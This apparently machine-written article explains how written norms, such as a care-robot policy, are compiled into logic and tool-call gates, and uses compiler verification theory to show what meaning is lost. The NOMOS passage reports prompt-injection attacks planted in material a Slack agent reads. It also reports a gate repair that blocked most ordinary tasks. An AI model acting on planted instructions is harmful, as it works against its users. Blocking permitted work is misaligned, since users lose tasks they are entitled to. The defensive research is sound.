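# Checking what is lost when written norms are compiled into machine rules

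## How a written norm becomes machine rules, and what can go missing

A norm is a rule about what someone must, may or must not do, such as a clause of a statute, a line in a professional code or a company's refund policy. People write norms in ordinary language for other people to read. Computers now apply many of them, in benefit offices, automated cars, care robots and software agents built on large language models. Someone must first translate each norm into a form the machine can run.

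In computer science, compilation means translating one computer language into another. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, extend the term to norms, using it for the translation from natural language into logic. In a slightly wider sense, it covers the whole route from the written text to the running program. That route usually has several compilation steps, each with its own source and target language, and part of the norm's meaning can be lost at any of them. A semantic loss occurs when the source norm and the compiled rule differ about at least one possible situation.

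*Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), written for the OECD, describes how a government rule typically becomes code. Lawmakers and policy experts decide what the rule should achieve, lawyers turn that intent into legal text, and a separate team works out from the text how to deliver the service. The businesses and agencies affected by the rule then interpret it for themselves, and often each writes its own code. The rule has therefore been interpreted at least twice before anyone starts coding, and any two of the resulting versions may disagree.

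### A policy for a care robot

Take a policy of three clauses for a robot that looks after a resident in a care home:

1. When the resident falls, call for help within 2 minutes, unless the resident refuses; a refusal does not count if the resident has hit their head.
2. If help was not called in time, alert the duty nurse at once.
3. Do not enter the bedroom without good reason; after a fall, entry is allowed.

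The policy is invented, but it closely resembles a published example. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype home robot for a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One of the robot's rules requires it to call emergency support within 4 minutes of finding the user on the floor, unless the user does not assent.

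The care-robot policy is short, but it contains seven kinds of parts, called normative constructs, each with a different function. An obligation requires an act, such as calling for help. A prohibition forbids one, such as entering the bedroom. A permission allows an act, and seems to add nothing without a related prohibition; "entry is allowed" matters here only because the same clause has just banned entry. An exception identifies cases where a norm does not apply, and exceptions can nest. In this policy, a refusal removes the duty to call for help, but a blow to the head restores it.

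A priority determines which of two norms applies when they conflict. The policy implies one, because after a fall the permission to enter must override the ban. A deadline sets the time by which an obligation must be met. Clause 2 contains a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when the robot has already failed in another duty, in this case the duty to call in time.

Some formal languages have several of these constructs built in. According to the summary in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025), each statement in the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language concerns either what an agent may do or what it must do, and is either strict or defeasible. A defeasible statement holds by default but can be overridden. Many compilation targets support far fewer of these constructs.

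### Down the chain

A common approach is to translate the written text into structured rules, then into a formal logic, and finally into executable code or a gate that blocks some of an agent's actions. Here is one way the policy can look at each stage.

| Clause | Structured rules | Logic without a clock | Gate that can only block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call for help | Complete | Call eventually | No duty to call |
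| 2. Alert the nurse | Complete | Never triggered | No duty to alert |
| 3. Bedroom | "Good reason" is a fixed list | Same list | Entry blocked unless the list or a fall applies |

Structured rules are still readable, but each part of a rule has its own slot. Troquard and colleagues start from a nursing-home rule about a robot that opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot instead keeps them shut and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. They rewrite this as a chain of IF, THEN, UNLESS and IN WHICH CASE, after noticing that the original used "tells" in two senses (the user asks, the robot says). A language model can fill in such forms too. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) does this for rules about who may use which resource, with slots for the strength of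 a rule ("must", "may", "should") and for its condition. The form rules out some mistakes, such as marking a prohibition "may". But the condition slot holds only a name, so something else has to determine whether the condition is true.

For the care robot, "good reason" now needs a value, so an engineer might list a smoke alarm, a call from the resident, and a scheduled visit. If the resident is choking and cannot call, the robot has a good reason to enter, but it stays outside because choking is not on the list. This is tightening, where the compiled rule forbids something the norm allows. If a scheduled visit falls while the resident is dressing and has asked for ten minutes alone, the list lets the robot in. This is weakening, where the compiled rule allows something the norm forbids. The list loses some of the norm's meaning in both ways, and making it longer or shorter mostly reduces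 one error while increasing the other.

The next step turns the structured rules into formulas. Troquard and colleagues give each fact and each duty a letter: *a* for the user asking, *d* for dressed, *h* for highly distressed, *o* for the duty to open, *n* for the duty not to open and *s* for the duty to explain. The curtain rule becomes

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o).

The formulas preserve the nested exceptions. The same pattern handles clause 1 of the care-robot policy. With *f* for a fall, *r* for a refusal, *k* for a knock to the head and *c* for the duty to call, it gives (f ∧ ¬r → c) ∧ (f ∧ r ∧ k → c). The 2-minute limit is lost because these formulas do not represent time. In the curtain example, the formula yields a duty to open the curtains, and a planning module then ensures that they are open "sometime in the future". A delay is harmless there, but a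 robot held to the same requirement could call for help three hours after a fall and still comply.

Losing the deadline also breaks clause 2. A duty to call eventually has not failed after two minutes, or even two days, because the call might still come. "Not called in time" therefore never becomes true, and the nurse never gets an alert, even if the formula for clause 2 copies its wording exactly. A logic with a clock avoids this problem. Calinescu and colleagues keep phrases such as "within 4 minutes" in their rules and map them to a process algebra that counts time in ticks.

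The last stage is the executable form of the rules. For agents built on language models, this is increasingly a gate on tool calls, which are the agent's requests to run a function such as changing a booking. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles written policies into such a gate, using two types of rule. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition holds, and a precondition blocks a call until some condition holds. The gate returns "allow" or "block" for every proposed call within microseconds, without using a language model.

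Such a gate suits clause 3 but not clause 1, because a robot that does nothing proposes no tool call for the gate to block. An engineer could partly enforce clause 1 by blocking every other tool until the robot has called for help. That would stop a robot from going back to the dishes after a fall, but a robot that stood motionless beside the resident would still comply fully. Clause 2 has the same problem. The refusal exception is the easiest part of clause 1 to enforce with a gate ("block the call for help if the resident has refused"), so a careless compilation could keep the exception and lose the duty it qualifies.

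Other designs can express what an agent must do. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) compile the policy of an in-car assistant into rules that an engine checks against each action the assistant drafts. One rule says that switching on the air conditioning requires closing any window that is more than 20% open. With the windows at 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the engine lists the two missing calls to close windows and returns the draft for revision. This is much closer to what clause 1 requires, but a rule becomes active only when the assistant has used or proposed one of its trigger tools. A fall is not a tool call, so it would not activate a rule by itself. The compiler also downgrades a rule to advice when it cannot validate the arguments of a required action.

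### Mistakes and forced losses

Some losses are errors in which the target language could have expressed the construct but the translator got it wrong. In a telecom test case, Yu and colleagues' compiler turned the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a ban on sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time one should be sent. When they replayed the rule over recorded runs that the agent had passed without a gate, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

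Other losses are forced, because no rule in the target language can express the clause. The missing clock and the missing duty to call are both forced losses. An error can be fixed by writing a better rule in the same language, but a forced loss requires a different language or another component to take over the duty.

Tests by Yu and colleagues show both a forced loss and a compiler error, as well as the effect of repairing the error. They wrote a one-page security policy for an agent in a simulated Slack workspace and attacked it by planting instructions in material that the agent reads. Without a gate, 70.5% of the attacks succeeded. The first vocabulary for gate rules could not express whether the user had named a given web address. This loss was forced, and 18.1% of the attacks got past the compiled gate. With a richer vocabulary, 14.3% still got past because of an error in compilation.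 The compiler had attached a condition that checks a "recipient" field to tools with no such field, so the rule never fired. An automatic repair substituted a broader condition. No attack succeeded after that, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Part of that fall may not be due to tightening, since the written policy may itself rule out some of those tasks. Still, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the repair does not preserve meaning exactly and errs toward refusal.

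The same missing fact can also weaken one rule and tighten another. If the care robot cannot tell whether the resident has hit their head, the condition in clause 1 has no value. In Yu and colleagues' gate, a prohibition with a missing fact lets the call through, while a precondition with a missing fact blocks it.

A loss can return even after someone has fixed it. In the first version of Calinescu and colleagues' rule, the robot could not call emergency support without the user's assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule never allowed the robot to call for one. Their analysis caught this, and the revised rule bars the call only if the user is responsive and withholds assent. But they describe the guardrail that enforces the revised rule at runtime as preventing the call unless the user assents or a higher-priority trigger, such as a smoke alarm, applies. Read literally, this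 description again omits the exception for unresponsive users. It may just be a loose summary of a correct guardrail, but only a comparison with the guardrail itself could confirm that.

Something can be absent from the compiled rules without being lost, because another part of the system may handle it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives a robot in a rehabilitation centre nine ethical rules and deliberately leaves severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary mission logic. This is reasonable if the mission logic does handle those problems, but nobody can tell from the nine rules whether it does.

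### Why the first step is different

A rule with a 2-minute limit and a formula that says "eventually" both have exact meanings, so anyone can show what is lost between them. A call after three hours satisfies the formula but breaks the rule. Loss in the step from prose to structured rules can't be demonstrated this way, because "good reason" has no formal meaning to compare the list against. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, makes the same distinction. One can prove that conclusions follow within a formal system, but whether the formalisation is correct and includes all the relevant rules and facts depends on context and the choice of mapping. He adds that legislators sometimes leave a text ambiguous on purpose, and that general wording has to cover cases that have not yet come up.

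Even the word "unless" can be read in more than one way, so whoever translates a norm into a rule has to choose a reading. Many people hear "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" as two claims: the robot opens the curtains if the user is dressed, and it keeps them shut if the user is undressed. Troquard and colleagues argue that only the first claim is part of the sentence's meaning. They use a test from the philosopher Paul Grice, under which a suggestion is not part of a sentence's meaning if the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. The speaker can cancel the second claim by adding "and if the user is undressed, it depends on how distressed they are". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) also notes that the word has more than one reading and replaces it with an explicit IF–THEN–ELSE.

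On Troquard and colleagues' reading, a refusal in clause 1 ends the robot's duty to call but still allows it to call. Calinescu and colleagues' rule explicitly bans calling for a time instead. The care home could want either policy. I doubt that analyzing the sentence could settle which one it wants, so someone has to ask the people who wrote the policy.

Human readers also supply exceptions that the text leaves out. Yu and colleagues' compiler translated "authenticate the user before any action" literally, into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication.

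*Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues, 2022) calls the underlying difficulty the congruence problem. The system should judge a situation lawful or unlawful exactly when a legal expert would. The team worked with a law firm and a car manufacturer on more than 160 German traffic rules relevant to motorway driving. They formalised 111, but only 62% of those completely, because the rest depend on terms they could define only in part or not at all. One rule requires drivers to keep, "generally", enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead. The lawyers could name some exceptions, such as driving in a convoy, but could not list them all. So the team wrote the rule twice, once to detect cases that certainly comply and once to detect cases that certainly do not. The machine gives no verdict on the cases in between. "Good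 reason" could be handled the same way, with one list of reasons that always suffice, another of reasons that never do, and a member of staff to decide the rest.

Some systems combine the informal and formal steps. In Yu and colleagues' compiler, a language model turns a clause into a candidate gate rule in a single pass. A bad rule may therefore come from a misreading of the prose or from a poor fit with the gate's vocabulary, and one cannot tell which from the rule alone. Automatic checks then repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 candidates for an airline policy because those rules could not function as written. Yu and colleagues point out that the checks do not establish that an item in the vocabulary means what the clause means.

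Four kinds of check address these losses. Trace links, the recorded connections between clauses and rules, show whether every clause has a rule and every rule has a clause behind it. A refinement proof shows that the lower of two formal descriptions can do only what the higher one allows. Scenario tests compare the verdicts of the source and the compiled rules on a chosen set of situations. A record of dropped constructs lists what a step left out or changed, why, and with what effect.

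## What it means for a translation to preserve a norm

Proving that a compiled rule preserves a norm requires a definition of "preserves". Researchers who verify compilers have developed several. All of them require both the source and the translation to have exact meanings, so for the care robot they apply only from the structured rules onwards.

The model case is CompCert, a compiler that turns C programs into assembly code, the instructions of a particular processor. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) describes it as the first commercially available optimizing compiler with a formal verification. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, explains that such a compiler is useful because engineers of safety-critical software prove things about their source code, and a compiler bug can invalidate all of those proofs. The same worry applies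 to norms, because a lawyer or an ethics board may approve the structured rules while the robot runs something else.

Leroy describes a program by its observable behaviours, which exclude internal calculations. A behaviour records whether the program finishes, runs for ever or "goes wrong" by attempting something undefined. It also includes a trace, the ordered list of the program's inputs and outputs. For the care robot, a trace might be "fall, call, enter bedroom".

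*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) defines a trace property as a set of allowed traces, and a program satisfies the property if all its traces belong to the set. We can therefore treat the structured rules as a program that can produce every trace the norm allows. Compiled rules weaken the norm if they can produce a trace the norm forbids, and they tighten it if they make an allowed trace impossible.

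### Forward simulation and refinement

Write S ⇓ B for "program S can show behaviour B", and let C be the compiled version of S. The strictest criterion is that both programs have exactly the same behaviours:

∀B, S ⇓ B ⇔ C ⇓ B

Leroy considers this too strong to be usable. The C language lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates the parts of an expression, so the compiled program may have fewer behaviours than the source. The care-robot policy also leaves choices open. It requires the robot to call for help but doesn't specify whom, so a robot that always calls the same doctor breaks no rule.

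A weaker criterion keeps only one direction:

∀B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B

Refinement means that the compiled program can do only what the source program could also have done, so the translation cannot weaken the norm. It is called trace refinement when the behaviours are traces, and Leroy also calls it backward simulation.

Forward simulation is the other direction:

∀B, S ⇓ B ⇒ C ⇓ B

The compiled program can do everything the source program can do. This is generally easier to prove, because the proof can follow the source program one step at a time. The prover defines a relation between source states and compiled states and shows that it holds at the start, and that for every step of the source, the compiled program has matching steps, with the same inputs and outputs, that lead to related states.

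In the simplest version, each step of the source program matches one step of the compiled program. But compilers add and remove steps, so Leroy also allows a source step to match several compiled steps or none. Without a further condition, a source program that loops forever without output could "match" a compiled program that has halted. Leroy prevents this by attaching a measure to the source states that must shrink whenever the compiled program takes no step, and that cannot shrink forever.

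Forward simulation alone does not rule out weakening. Suppose the source rules require the robot to call for help after every fall. The compiled robot has two internal processes, and depending on which finishes first, it either calls for help or goes back to washing dishes. Forward simulation holds because the compiled robot can do everything the source does, but it can also ignore a fall.

This cannot happen if the compiled program C is deterministic, meaning that it has only one possible behaviour. Suppose C shows behaviour B. The source S has at least one behaviour, B′, and by forward simulation C can show B′ too. Since C has only one behaviour, B′ must be B, so S could have shown B. Forward simulation therefore implies refinement in this case. Leroy found determinism easy to prove for CompCert because its target is single-threaded assembly code. He also assumes a deterministic environment,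 where the program's earlier outputs fix its later inputs.

This shortcut is harder to use for norms. An agent built on a language model usually chooses its outputs partly at random, although a gate on its tool calls can be deterministic. The source norms also usually allow several behaviours in the same situation. If the rules let the robot either enter after a fall or wait outside, forward simulation requires the compiled robot to be able to do both, but a deterministic robot can do only one. The step that chooses among allowed behaviours therefore needs a direct proof of refinement. Forward simulation can be used once no choices remain.

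Leroy's guarantee also covers only "safe" source programs, which never go wrong. He gives the example of a division by zero whose result the program never uses. An optimizing compiler deletes the division, so the compiled program carries on where the source would have failed. CompCert's documentation therefore says that the compiled program "improves on one of the allowed observable behaviors" of the source, where "improves" means doing something else at the point where the source would have gone wrong. Suppose the care robot's structured rules give no defined result when the robot can't tell whether the resident has hit their head. A proof of this kind would then allow the robot to do anything from that point on, including things the care home might not consider an improvement.

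If a compiled program refines a safe source program, it satisfies any specification that reviewers have shown the source satisfies. One could also prove this directly for one specification at a time, without proving refinement. In Leroy's example, the specification is "print a prime number", the source prints 7, and the compiled program prints 11. Both programs satisfy the specification, although the compiled program does not refine the source. But a change in the specification can force someone to redo the proof, which matters for norms because legislators and managers amend them.

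A verified compiler may also reject a program. By Leroy's definition, a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified, although it is useless, and so would a rule translator that rejected every clause. The proof establishes that every compiled rule means the same as its source clause (faithfulness), but not that every relevant clause has a compiled rule (coverage).

Translation validation is an alternative to proving the translator correct for all inputs. After each run, a separate program called a validator compares the source with the output and rejects the output unless it can establish that the two agree. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler with a proven validator gives guarantees as strong as those of a verified compiler. This approach suits language models, since nobody can currently prove that one translates every rule correctly. But a validator cannot check the first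 step, from prose to structured rules, either.

Each of these criteria holds for a whole translation if it holds for every step, so a team can prove the steps separately. Leroy's part of CompCert passes through six intermediate languages, and he reports that many translations that compiler textbooks treat as obvious were surprisingly tricky to prove correct. The developers of Catala, a programming language for legislation, have proved a theorem of this general kind for a central step of their compiler.

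### Source and target traces with different events

The formulas above use the same B on both sides, so they assume that source and target traces contain the same kinds of events. That assumption fails when the structured rules have a clock and the formulas compiled from them do not. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, extend refinement to such cases. They add a relation ~ between traces, where s ~ t means that the target trace t counts as a translation of the source trace s. A compiler is correct for this relation if

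∀W ∀t, W↓ ⇝ t ⇒ ∃s, s ~ t and W ⇝ s

W is a source program, W↓ is its compiled version, and ⇝ means "can produce the trace". Whenever the compiled program produces a trace t, the source program can produce a trace that counts as the same under ~. If ~ is equality, this is ordinary trace refinement.

Verified compilers already use other relations. Programs compiled by CakeML, another verified compiler, can run out of memory, which never happens in a source trace, so its relation allows a target trace to end early with an out-of-memory event. CompCert's relation allows the target trace to continue in any way after the point where the source goes wrong.

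Forward simulation may also not be enough to prove refinement when the relation is something other than equality. Abate and colleagues discuss a compiler that turns "true" and "false" into numbers. Every positive number corresponds to "true", but the compiler always writes 1. A forward simulation that covers only the input 1 proves nothing about the input 2. The care robot would have this problem if the rules had a yes-or-no entry for a blow to the head, while the sensor reported severity from 0 to 3. The forward simulation would then have to cover every positive number the sensor could report.

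A badly chosen relation makes the theorem worthless. If ~ relates every source trace to every target trace, then every compiler is correct. Abate and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which s ~ t holds whenever some program can produce s before compilation and t after it. Every compiler is correct for this relation too, because whatever the compiler does counts as a correct translation.

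They define two maps to find out what a particular relation preserves. Let π_S be a property of source traces and π_T a property of target traces.

τ(π_S) = { t | ∃s, s ~ t and s ∈ π_S }

σ(π_T) = { s | ∀t, s ~ t ⇒ t ∈ π_T }

The map τ, called the existential image, takes a source property π_S to the set of target traces that translate at least one source trace satisfying π_S. If the source program satisfies π_S, then τ(π_S) is the strongest property that every correct compiler guarantees for the compiled program. The map σ, called the universal image, takes a target property π_T to the set of source traces whose translations all satisfy π_T. This set is the weakest property one has to prove of the source program to be sure that the compiled program satisfies π_T.

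Abate and colleagues prove that compiler correctness for ~ is equivalent to preserving every source property through τ, and also to securing every target property through σ. Anyone who has the correctness theorem can therefore apply τ to a clause to find what the theorem guarantees for it.

### Working out the deadline

One example is the step from the care robot's structured rules, which have a clock, to the logic, which has none. This example ignores refusals to keep the calculation short. A source trace s includes times, such as "fall at 0:00, call at 1:30". A target trace t gives only the order of events, such as "fall, call". The natural relation is s ~ t when deleting the times from s gives t.

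Let π_S be "every fall is followed by a call within 2 minutes". The target trace "fall, call" belongs to τ(π_S), because it translates "fall at 0:00, call at 1:30", which meets the deadline. "Fall, wash dishes, call" belongs to it too, because the robot could conceivably wash a dish and still call within two minutes. In fact, every trace in which a call follows each fall belongs to τ(π_S), since one can always choose times that are close enough together. A trace with a fall and no later call does not, whatever times one chooses. So:

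τ("call within 2 minutes") = "call at some time"

The correctness theorem still holds. Whenever the compiled rules produce "fall, call", the source rules could have produced "fall at 0:00, call at 1:30", and the two traces are related. Suppose the robot calls after three hours. Without times, its trace is still "fall, call", which is still related to a 90-second response that never took place.

Mapping the result back to the source shows what was lost. The resulting set, σ(τ(π_S)), contains every timed trace in which a call follows each fall, however late. It necessarily includes all of π_S, but it also includes the trace with the call after three hours. The extra traces are exactly the violations that the formula cannot distinguish from compliance. An auditor can map any clause to the target and back in the same way. The target can express the clause exactly if this returns the original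 set, and otherwise the added traces are the violations it can no longer rule out.

Dropping the time limit also affects whether a log can prove a violation. "Call within 2 minutes" is a safety property, which means that a finite part of a trace can be enough to show a violation, in this case two minutes without a call after a fall. "Call at some time" isn't a safety property, since the call might still come, so no log of a robot that is still running could prove a violation.

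The robot does have a clock, so times reappear when it acts on the formulas. In this second step, the formulas are the source and the robot's timed actions are the target. Let π_T be "call within 2 minutes". σ(π_T) contains only the untimed traces that meet the deadline under every possible timing. This excludes "fall, call", since the call could come three hours after the fall, and leaves only traces without a fall. Proving the deadline by reasoning about the formulas alone would therefore require proving that the resident never falls. Abate and colleagues get a starker result for programs that can run out of memory. If a target property rules out running out of memory, σ maps it to the empty set, so no reasoning about the source can establish it.

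Ignoring time can also leak secrets. Suppose the policy requires that visitors can't tell from the robot's behaviour whether the resident has fallen. In rules without a clock, the robot answers the door the same way whether or not there has been a fall. But if the real robot takes 40 seconds longer after a fall, a visitor who notices the delay can infer that the resident fell. Abate and colleagues show that a compiler that is correct for a relation that ignores time preserves secrecy only against observers who cannot measure time.

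The two steps can also be combined. Kruse, Backes and Patrignani (2023), in *Secure Composition of Robust and Optimising Compilers*, relate the first and last traces of a chain if some intermediate trace links them. They prove that, under a condition on the relations, two secure compilers in sequence preserve roughly the intersection of what each preserves. For the care robot, "call after 90 seconds" in the structured rules becomes "call" in the logic, which the robot may carry out as "call after three hours". The combined relation treats the first and last as equivalent. The languages at both ends have clocks, so an auditor who compared only those two would not notice that anything was missing.

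The auditor therefore has to inspect the relation as well as the proof. Abate and colleagues note that outsiders can trust a machine-checked proof without understanding it, but must still deeply understand the statement it proves. The relation is part of that statement, and a proof checker does not test whether it is a good one. The fix here is to keep time in the target traces, for example with a clock event as in the process algebra tock-CSP. The relation can then require the times to agree, and τ returns the two-minute deadline unchanged.

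### Why a robot that does nothing can pass

Trace refinement requires every trace of the compiled system to be in the allowed set. A prohibition removes traces from that set, and a system that refines the norm cannot produce them, so refinement preserves prohibitions. It can also preserve obligations if the traces record enough information. For example, if they record time, a fall followed by two minutes without a call is outside the allowed set, so a robot that does nothing after a fall violates clause 1.

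The motionless robot, however, refines any policy that consists only of prohibitions, because it never does anything the policy bans. It got past the gate that can only block for the same reason.

Permissions have no such protection. "After a fall, entry is allowed" only restores some traces that the ban on entry had removed, and refinement lets the compiled system drop any allowed trace, including those. So if a compiler turns clause 3 into a complete ban on entering the bedroom, the result passes the check just as a correct translation does.

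Requiring the compiled robot to have exactly the allowed traces would be too strict. A robot that always calls for help within 5 seconds would fail, because the policy also allows a call after 119 seconds. The requirement is also too lax, because a robot whose door mechanism jams after some falls has the same traces as one whose door always works. Both can produce "fall" and "fall, enter", although the first robot sometimes can't enter when the resident needs help.

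### Modal refinement

Modal refinement separates what a system may do from what must remain possible. Larsen and Thomsen introduced the idea in *A modal process logic* (1988), and Larsen defines it in *Modal Specifications*. A modal specification consists of states and two kinds of steps between them. An implementation is allowed to have the "may" steps and required to have the "must" steps. Every must step is also a may step. Larsen calls this use of the words "a deontic one", meaning it concerns duty and permission.

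Specification S refines specification T if one can pair up their states, beginning with the two initial states, so that every pair (S, T) meets two conditions for every action a:

1. If S has a may step a to S′, then T has a may step a to some T′, and (S′, T′) is also a pair.
2. If T has a must step a to T′, then S has a must step a to some S′, and (S′, T′) is also a pair.

The first condition prevents a refinement from adding anything the original did not allow, and the second prevents it from removing anything the original required. *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) informally describes refinement as deleting may steps or turning them into must steps. A finished implementation has no optional steps left, so all its steps are must steps.

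To apply this to clause 3, leave aside the other good reasons for entry and use two states, "quiet" and "after a fall". In the quiet state, entry is not even a may step. A fall is a must step into the second state, because the robot has to register it. The author of the specification then has to decide what kind of step entry is after a fall. If it is only a may step, the builder can leave it out. If it is a must step, every refinement has to keep it. The phrase "entry is allowed" fits either choice, so the care home has to say whether it is merely lifting a ban or guaranteeing that the robot can get in. With entry as a must step, the two kinds of refinement give different results:

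| Robot | Trace refinement | Modal refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Never able to enter | Passes | Fails |
| Able to enter only after some falls | Passes | Fails |
| Able to enter after every fall, and only then | Passes | Passes |
| Able to enter at any time | Fails | Fails |

The robot in the first row violates the second condition because the specification has a must step for entry after a fall and the robot has no matching step. The robot with the faulty door has two possible states after a fall, and one of them lacks the entry step, so it also violates the second condition. The last robot violates the first condition because it can enter from the quiet state.

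A must step has to remain available but need not be taken, so a robot that could enter after a fall but never did would still pass. Larsen notes that modal specifications seem unable to express liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. The duty to call for help therefore still depends on a clock in the traces and a deadline that excludes late calls.

Larsen's theory can also show why a refinement fails. He proves that S refines T exactly when S has every property that T has, where the properties are formulas in a small logic. So whenever a refinement fails, some formula holds for T but not for S. For the first two robots in the table, one such formula is [fall]⟨enter⟩true, which means "after every fall, entry is possible". This is more useful to an auditor than a bare "no" because it identifies the permission that the compiled rules have lost.

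Optional steps also make it possible to specify clauses separately. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) describes a sensor system with one specification for answering requests and another for logging measurements. Written as ordinary transition systems, they conflict, because each excludes actions that the other requires. If each treats the other's actions as may steps, a single implementation can satisfy both. Clause 3 of the care-robot policy can likewise allow calls for help and leave clause 1 to require them.

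Sometimes the clauses conflict. For example, another rule might ban all entry at night, while clause 3 guarantees entry after a fall. Antonik and colleagues describe mixed specifications, which drop the condition that every required step is also allowed. A mixed specification can express both rules, and checking whether any implementation exists can then reveal the conflict. Someone can then decide openly which rule takes priority, instead of leaving the choice to the compiler.

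Bruns's *Applying Process Refinement to a Safety-Relevant System* uses modal specifications for an air transport application. It models failures as *may* steps and recovery procedures as *must* steps, so an implementation that cannot fail is acceptable, but one that can fail must provide for recovery. The care robot's duty to alert the nurse has a similar structure, but a contrary-to-duty obligation requires the robot to send the alert, not merely to be able to send it.

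Modal refinement can raise false alarms. If one specification refines another, every implementation of the first also implements the second, so passing the check is conclusive. But Antonik and colleagues show two specifications with identical implementations where one does not refine the other. An auditor comparing two intermediate descriptions may therefore see the check fail although no permission has been lost. This cannot happen when the lower description is a finished implementation, because implementing the specification is then defined as passing the check.

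## Constructs that a target language cannot hold

A separating pair is two norms that disagree about some situation but have the same translation. Such a pair proves that the translation has lost something, because the compiled rules can give only one verdict on that situation, and that verdict is wrong under at least one of the norms.

Suppose one care home requires its robot to call for help within 2 minutes of a fall, and another allows 4 hours. In the logic without a clock, both policies become "call at some time", even though a call after 3 hours breaks the 2-minute policy but not the 4-hour one.

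This pair shows that one translator loses the difference between a prompt call and a late one. Every other translator into the same language must lose it too, because without times the two calls have the same trace, so no formula in that language can distinguish them.

The separating situation is also a good test. Anyone can run the compiled rules on a call made after three hours and ask the care home whether it agrees with the verdict. A random scenario is less likely to reveal the loss, because the call would probably come on time in most scenarios.

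Some pairs are harder to spot. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, translate duties into answer set programming, where a solver searches for combinations of facts that satisfy a list of rules and constraints. Consider these two sentences:

- It ought to be that, if the robot misses the call, it alerts the nurse.
- If the robot misses the call, it ought to alert the nurse.

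Gupta and colleagues translate "it ought to be that if a call is missed, an alert is sent" and "if a call is missed, an alert ought to be sent" into the same constraint, which rules out a missed call without an alert. They call the match a coincidence and explain that the sentences differ in where one checks for a missed call. When "ought" covers the whole sentence, one checks in the ideal worlds, where everyone does what they should. When it covers only the alert, one checks in the actual world. This matters most for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation is breached, because the breach happens in the actual world and never in the ideal ones.

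### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard example in 1963. It has four sentences:

1. You ought to go and help your neighbours.
2. If you go, you ought to tell them you are coming.
3. If you don't go, you ought not to tell them you are coming.
4. You don't go.

Most readers find these sentences consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A good formalisation should keep both features.

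Standard deontic logic has trouble doing so. In this logic, O*p* means that *p* is true in every ideal world. Two principles matter here. If O(*p* → *q*) and O*p* hold, then O*q* holds. And nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so O*p* and O¬*p* cannot both hold. Let *h* stand for helping and *t* for telling. Sentence 1 is then O*h* and sentence 4 is ¬*h*, but sentences 2 and 3 can take different forms. Steen and Fuenmayor (2022), in *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning (extended version)*, compare three versions:

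| Version | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | Contradiction |
| B | O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| C | h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

In version A, sentences 1 and 2 imply O*t*, while sentences 3 and 4 imply O¬*t*. These contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, including a duty to kill your neighbours, to use Steen and Fuenmayor's example.

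Version B is consistent, but sentence 3 is now redundant. Under sentence 1, you go in every ideal world, so any statement that begins "if you don't go" is automatically true in all of them. O(¬*h* → ¬*t*) and O(¬*h* → *t*) are therefore both true. Sentence 3 and its opposite form a separating pair because adding either one to sentence 1 changes nothing.

Version C moves the problem to sentence 2. Since you don't go, "if you go" is false, and the whole conditional is true whatever comes after it. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) notes that, in general, a duty written this way holds in every state where its condition is false. For a robot that calls in time, "if you missed the call, alert the nurse" and "if you missed the call, wash the dishes" are therefore both true.

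Oddly, Steen and Fuenmayor later report that an automated prover found version C contradictory too, and they don't explain why. One possible cause is that the prover treated "you don't go" as true in every possible world. That alone would contradict sentence 1, because a duty to go requires an ideal world in which you do go.

Dyadic deontic logic avoids these problems by building the condition into the duty. O(*t* | *h*) means that, given *h*, it ought to be that *t*. In one common interpretation, whether you should tell depends on the best worlds in which you go, and whether you should keep quiet depends on the best worlds in which you stay home. The two duties concern different worlds, so they don't conflict, and neither is automatically true.

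As written, the care-robot policy doesn't produce the paradox, because it requires an alert after a missed call but doesn't forbid one after a timely call. If, to spare the nurse false alarms, the care home adds "don't alert the nurse if you called in time", the policy has the same structure as Chisholm's example.

Real legislation also has duties of this kind. Article 20 of the European AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take corrective action if they have reason to think a system doesn't conform to the Act. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) put this into Chisholm's form by adding that providers of compliant systems must not take corrective action. They concede in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading. Under that reading, no opposing duty would produce the contradiction in version A. They report that dyadic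 logic could represent selected contrary-to-duty obligations from the Act without problems, and that automated tools could reason with the result.

### Three outcomes and two verdicts

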